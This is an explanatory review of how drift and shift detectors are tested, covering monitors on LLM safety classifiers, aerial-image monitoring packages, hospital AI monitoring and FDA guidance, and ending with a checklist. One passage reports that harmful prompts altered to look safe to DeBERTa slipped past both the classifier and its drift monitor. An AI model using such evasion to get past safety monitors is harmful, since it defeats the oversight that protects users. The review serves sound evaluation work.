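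The threshold was meant to give a false alarm in 3% of unshifted streams. On the paired streams, the actual rates were 2.0% for Text-Moderation, 3.0% for Llama Guard, 8.0% for ShieldGemma and 9.5% for DeBERTa. Each figure comes from 200 runs, but all the runs used the same 500 prompts, which had also helped set the threshold. The early alarms in the shifted streams are a better check because the harmless prompts in those streams came from a separate collection. They occurred in 68 of 800 runs (8.5%), almost three times the intended rate.

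The small number of calibration runs could explain much of this. For each threshold, Leong ran 50 unshifted streams, recorded the highest statistic in each, and took the 97th percentile of those 50 values. That percentile depends on the top two or three values. By a rough calculation, a threshold set at the second highest of 50 independent values can have a true rate of false alarms between 0.5% and 11%. The rates for all four classifiers fall within that range, so the differences between them may come from chance in how the thresholds were set. With 1,000 independent runs, the true rate would usually lie between 2% and 4%.

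More runs would not have helped with false alarms caused by a change in normal traffic. Leong ran a mixture of harmless prompts from five sources, including conversations, computer code and creative writing, through DeBERTa's monitor. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. After Leong reset the threshold on a representative sample of the mixture, the rate fell to 2.6%.

Leong first removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored as probably harmful, which included 62% of the creative writing. Real users would still send such prompts, so the increase could be larger in practice.

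#### How the set-up changes the ranking

Leong also introduced shifted prompts gradually, over 50 steps, until they made up 20% of the stream. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor detected 87% of these shifts at a threshold with a 4% false alarm rate, and 73% and 67% at two other thresholds, both with 2% false alarm rates. Each figure comes from only 30 streams, but the differences show how easily a looser threshold can be mistaken for a better detector.

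Giving detectors reference samples of different sizes can also distort a comparison between them. In another test, shifted prompts rose to 30% of the stream. A betting monitor with 500 reference scores detected all ten shifts, while a Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor with 100 detected four. When Leong gave both monitors the same 500 scores, both detected all ten, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor was faster, taking 72 prompts on average compared with 123 for the betting monitor. Leong withdrew an earlier claim that the betting monitor was better at detecting weak shifts.

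The betting monitor raised no false alarms in 40 streams, but the two-sided 95% interval for its false alarm rate extends to 8.8%. The streams were also drawn from the same scores used to compute its reference average, so they were not an independent test.

In a simulation where 12% of prompts were shifted, CUSUM detected every shift, after 88 prompts on average, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor detected 55%, after 1,421. However, CUSUM's false alarm rate on mixed normal traffic was near 100% in one run of the experiment and 6.6% in another. Leong could not reconcile the two results and does not claim that CUSUM handles mixed traffic.

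#### What the shifts represent

Leong compared mostly harmful prompts with a harmless reference. This changed the composition of the traffic, but the study did not test whether accuracy fell, so the 86.8% does not measure how well the monitor detects a loss of accuracy. Even a safety classifier that recognised every harmful prompt would set off its monitor, because it would score those prompts very differently from the harmless ones.

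A small extra test by Leong showed the opposite case, using 22 harmful prompts altered so that DeBERTa scored them as safe. DeBERTa's monitor missed this shift in 38 of 40 runs because most of the altered prompts scored like harmless ones. Only 22 prompts would be hard to detect in a window of 100 or 200 anyway, but this was the only shift chosen because the classifier misclassified the prompts.

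Some collections also didn't match their labels. The software cut each text to 1,000 characters, so for 200 of the 300 long texts the classifiers received only the harmless part. In a sample of the paraphrases, 14% to 20% were refusals by the language model that was supposed to write them. Leong found both problems, which a detection rate alone would not have revealed, by checking the texts.

### Two monitoring packages on aerial photographs

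A team that installs a ready-made package faces the same questions. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* compared eight methods, four each from the free packages Alibi-Detect and NannyML. The researchers trained networks on one collection of aerial photographs and tested the detectors on two others, in windows of 16, 32 and 64 images.

Alibi-Detect's Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up squared gaps between two cumulative distributions, was the method that scored highly even with 16 images. A NannyML method based on Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between distributions, had a low rate with small windows and improved with larger ones.

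The comparison does not include a false alarm rate for windows, so the Cramér–von Mises test may be more powerful or may only have a looser threshold. Running both methods on windows of held-out photographs from the original collection would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

The six methods in the paper's main table judge single images. With thresholds loose enough to catch 95% of the shifted photographs, they also raised false alarms on 83% to 88% of the ordinary ones.

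Whether an alarm indicated harm depended on the network. On one of the new collections, accuracy fell by 9.3 points for a small network, ResNet-18, and by 4.6 for a larger one, ViT-B/16. A team that tolerates a drop of up to five points would need an alarm for the first network but not for the second, even though both classified the same photographs.

The reported processing times don't include the time needed to fill a window. A drone that takes a photograph every two seconds needs more than two minutes to collect 64, so collecting the photographs may delay detection more than processing them does.

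### Evidence from hospitals

In their study of Canadian chest X-rays, Kore and colleagues tested graded shifts as well as the arrival of COVID-19, replacing between 5% and 50% of a sample with X-rays of patients from one group. With 4,000 X-rays in each sample, their combined detector flagged the shift when 5% were replaced with X-rays of patients aged 18 to 35, but only at 30% for patients over 65 and 40% for men. With 500 X-rays, it did not detect the added men at any level tested.

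The COVID-19 test used samples of 500, so it could have missed other moderate changes. Kore and colleagues also did not correct for repeated testing. A monthly test at the 5% level would raise two or three alarms by chance over the 50 months of pre-pandemic data.

Recent reports from hospitals describe problems that differ from those in most detector tests. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring of 17 radiology programs at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. Most of these programs outline organs or process images, and together they run more than 10,000 times a week.

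Two of the main problems were discovered when a program's weekly count fell to zero. In one case, staff had renamed a type of scan, so the system no longer sent it to the program. In the other, a change to the technical systems had cut off the supply of images. A detector that waits for a full window of images would never raise an alarm if images stopped arriving, so a test protocol should include an interrupted feed.

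Another program often failed on scans from a new type of CT scanner. Cook and colleagues traced the failures to very large images and thin slices, and stopped sending those scans to it. When it failed, specialists had to outline the arteries themselves, which took a median of 44 minutes, compared with 19 when they could correct the program's version. Cook and colleagues give no false alarm rate, although the monitoring system also sends an alert for every new scanner model and for values outside the previous range.

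#### Alarms that chance could explain

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) simulated the monitoring of two commercial chest X-ray products with past images from two British hospital trusts. For each finding, such as a mass, they charted whether the product reported it more or less often than expected for patients of that age and sex. They set each chart's limit so that about 5% of 5,000 simulated runs without a change would raise a false alarm.

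The charts produced four signals, and chance could explain some or all of them. Each finding had one chart for increases and one for decreases. If each of the two products covered 20 findings, there would be 80 charts, which would produce four false alarms on average. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for the number of charts.

A separate check for unusual images flagged 78 of 898 X-rays, or 8.7%. Most of the flagged images had a real fault, such as poor positioning, but the 8.7% rate is not evidence of drift because the researchers had set the threshold from the same X-rays, slightly above the value that 10% of them exceed. A threshold set this way would flag nearly 10% of any collection it was set from.

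These results come from one trust because the system kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the other trust's data had expired before the researchers extracted them. A hospital that wants to investigate an alarm, or count its false alarms after a year, has to keep its records longer.

Luis and colleagues also asked clinicians to accept or reject the products' results. At the second trust, the modelled acceptance rate rose from about 70% to just over 80% in ten sessions. The clinicians may have learned when to trust the software, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. A monitor that counts accepted results as correct would show improved accuracy in either case.

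#### Checking whether an alarm mattered

*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a follow-up that other teams could copy. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, used a model to predict which chronic patients would need hospital care. In mid-2023, its monitor detected a real change in the recorded results of the lactate dehydrogenase blood test. The team then ran the model on data from every three months until September 2024, both with and without a correction for the change.

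According to the report, the same change in a more important feature could have affected the final risk score, which implies that this change had little effect. The alarm was correct, but the change it detected was probably harmless. The comparison needed no outcome labels because it measured only how much the predictions changed.

Some uses of AI remove the people who would normally notice mistakes. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers software that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist. It suggests that radiologists read a random sample of these X-rays, since voluntary reports of harm are probably too rare to rely on. If they read 300 and find no missed disease, the software probably misses disease in fewer than 1% of the X-rays it reports as normal.

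### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical AI, issued draft guidance in January 2025 on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their use. According to *AI as health care*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the agency increasingly expects developers to monitor performance after sale and identify drift. The final version of the guidance is on the B-list of an FDA agenda, which has lower priority than the A-list. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include AI guidance.

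FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked hospitals and companies which measures they use, what triggers a closer evaluation, and how they define and respond to drops in performance. None of its questions mentions false alarm rates, and it states that it is not guidance. In August, FDA (2026) also asked for views on monitoring medical devices that use generative AI.

The FDA may collect more evidence itself. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports a contract for a system to track AI devices after approval. There are more than 1,600 such devices. For now, a hospital has to decide how many false alarms it can accept and ask suppliers for evidence that their monitors stay within that limit.

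### A checklist for someone else's detector

1. Did the test include data without a shift, separate from the data that set the threshold?
2. How many independent runs without a shift were there? With fewer than about 60, even a perfect record cannot rule out a 5% false alarm rate.
3. Did the normal data include the sites, seasons and kinds of user that the detector will meet?
4. Does the false alarm rate apply to one feature, one round of tests or a whole year?
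5. Did competing detectors have the same false alarm rate and the same reference data?
6. Did anyone measure the classifier's performance on the shifted data, and did the test include harmless shifts?
7. Does the delay include the time to fill a window, and how many shifts did the detector miss?
8. Did anyone look at the inputs that the classifier actually received?
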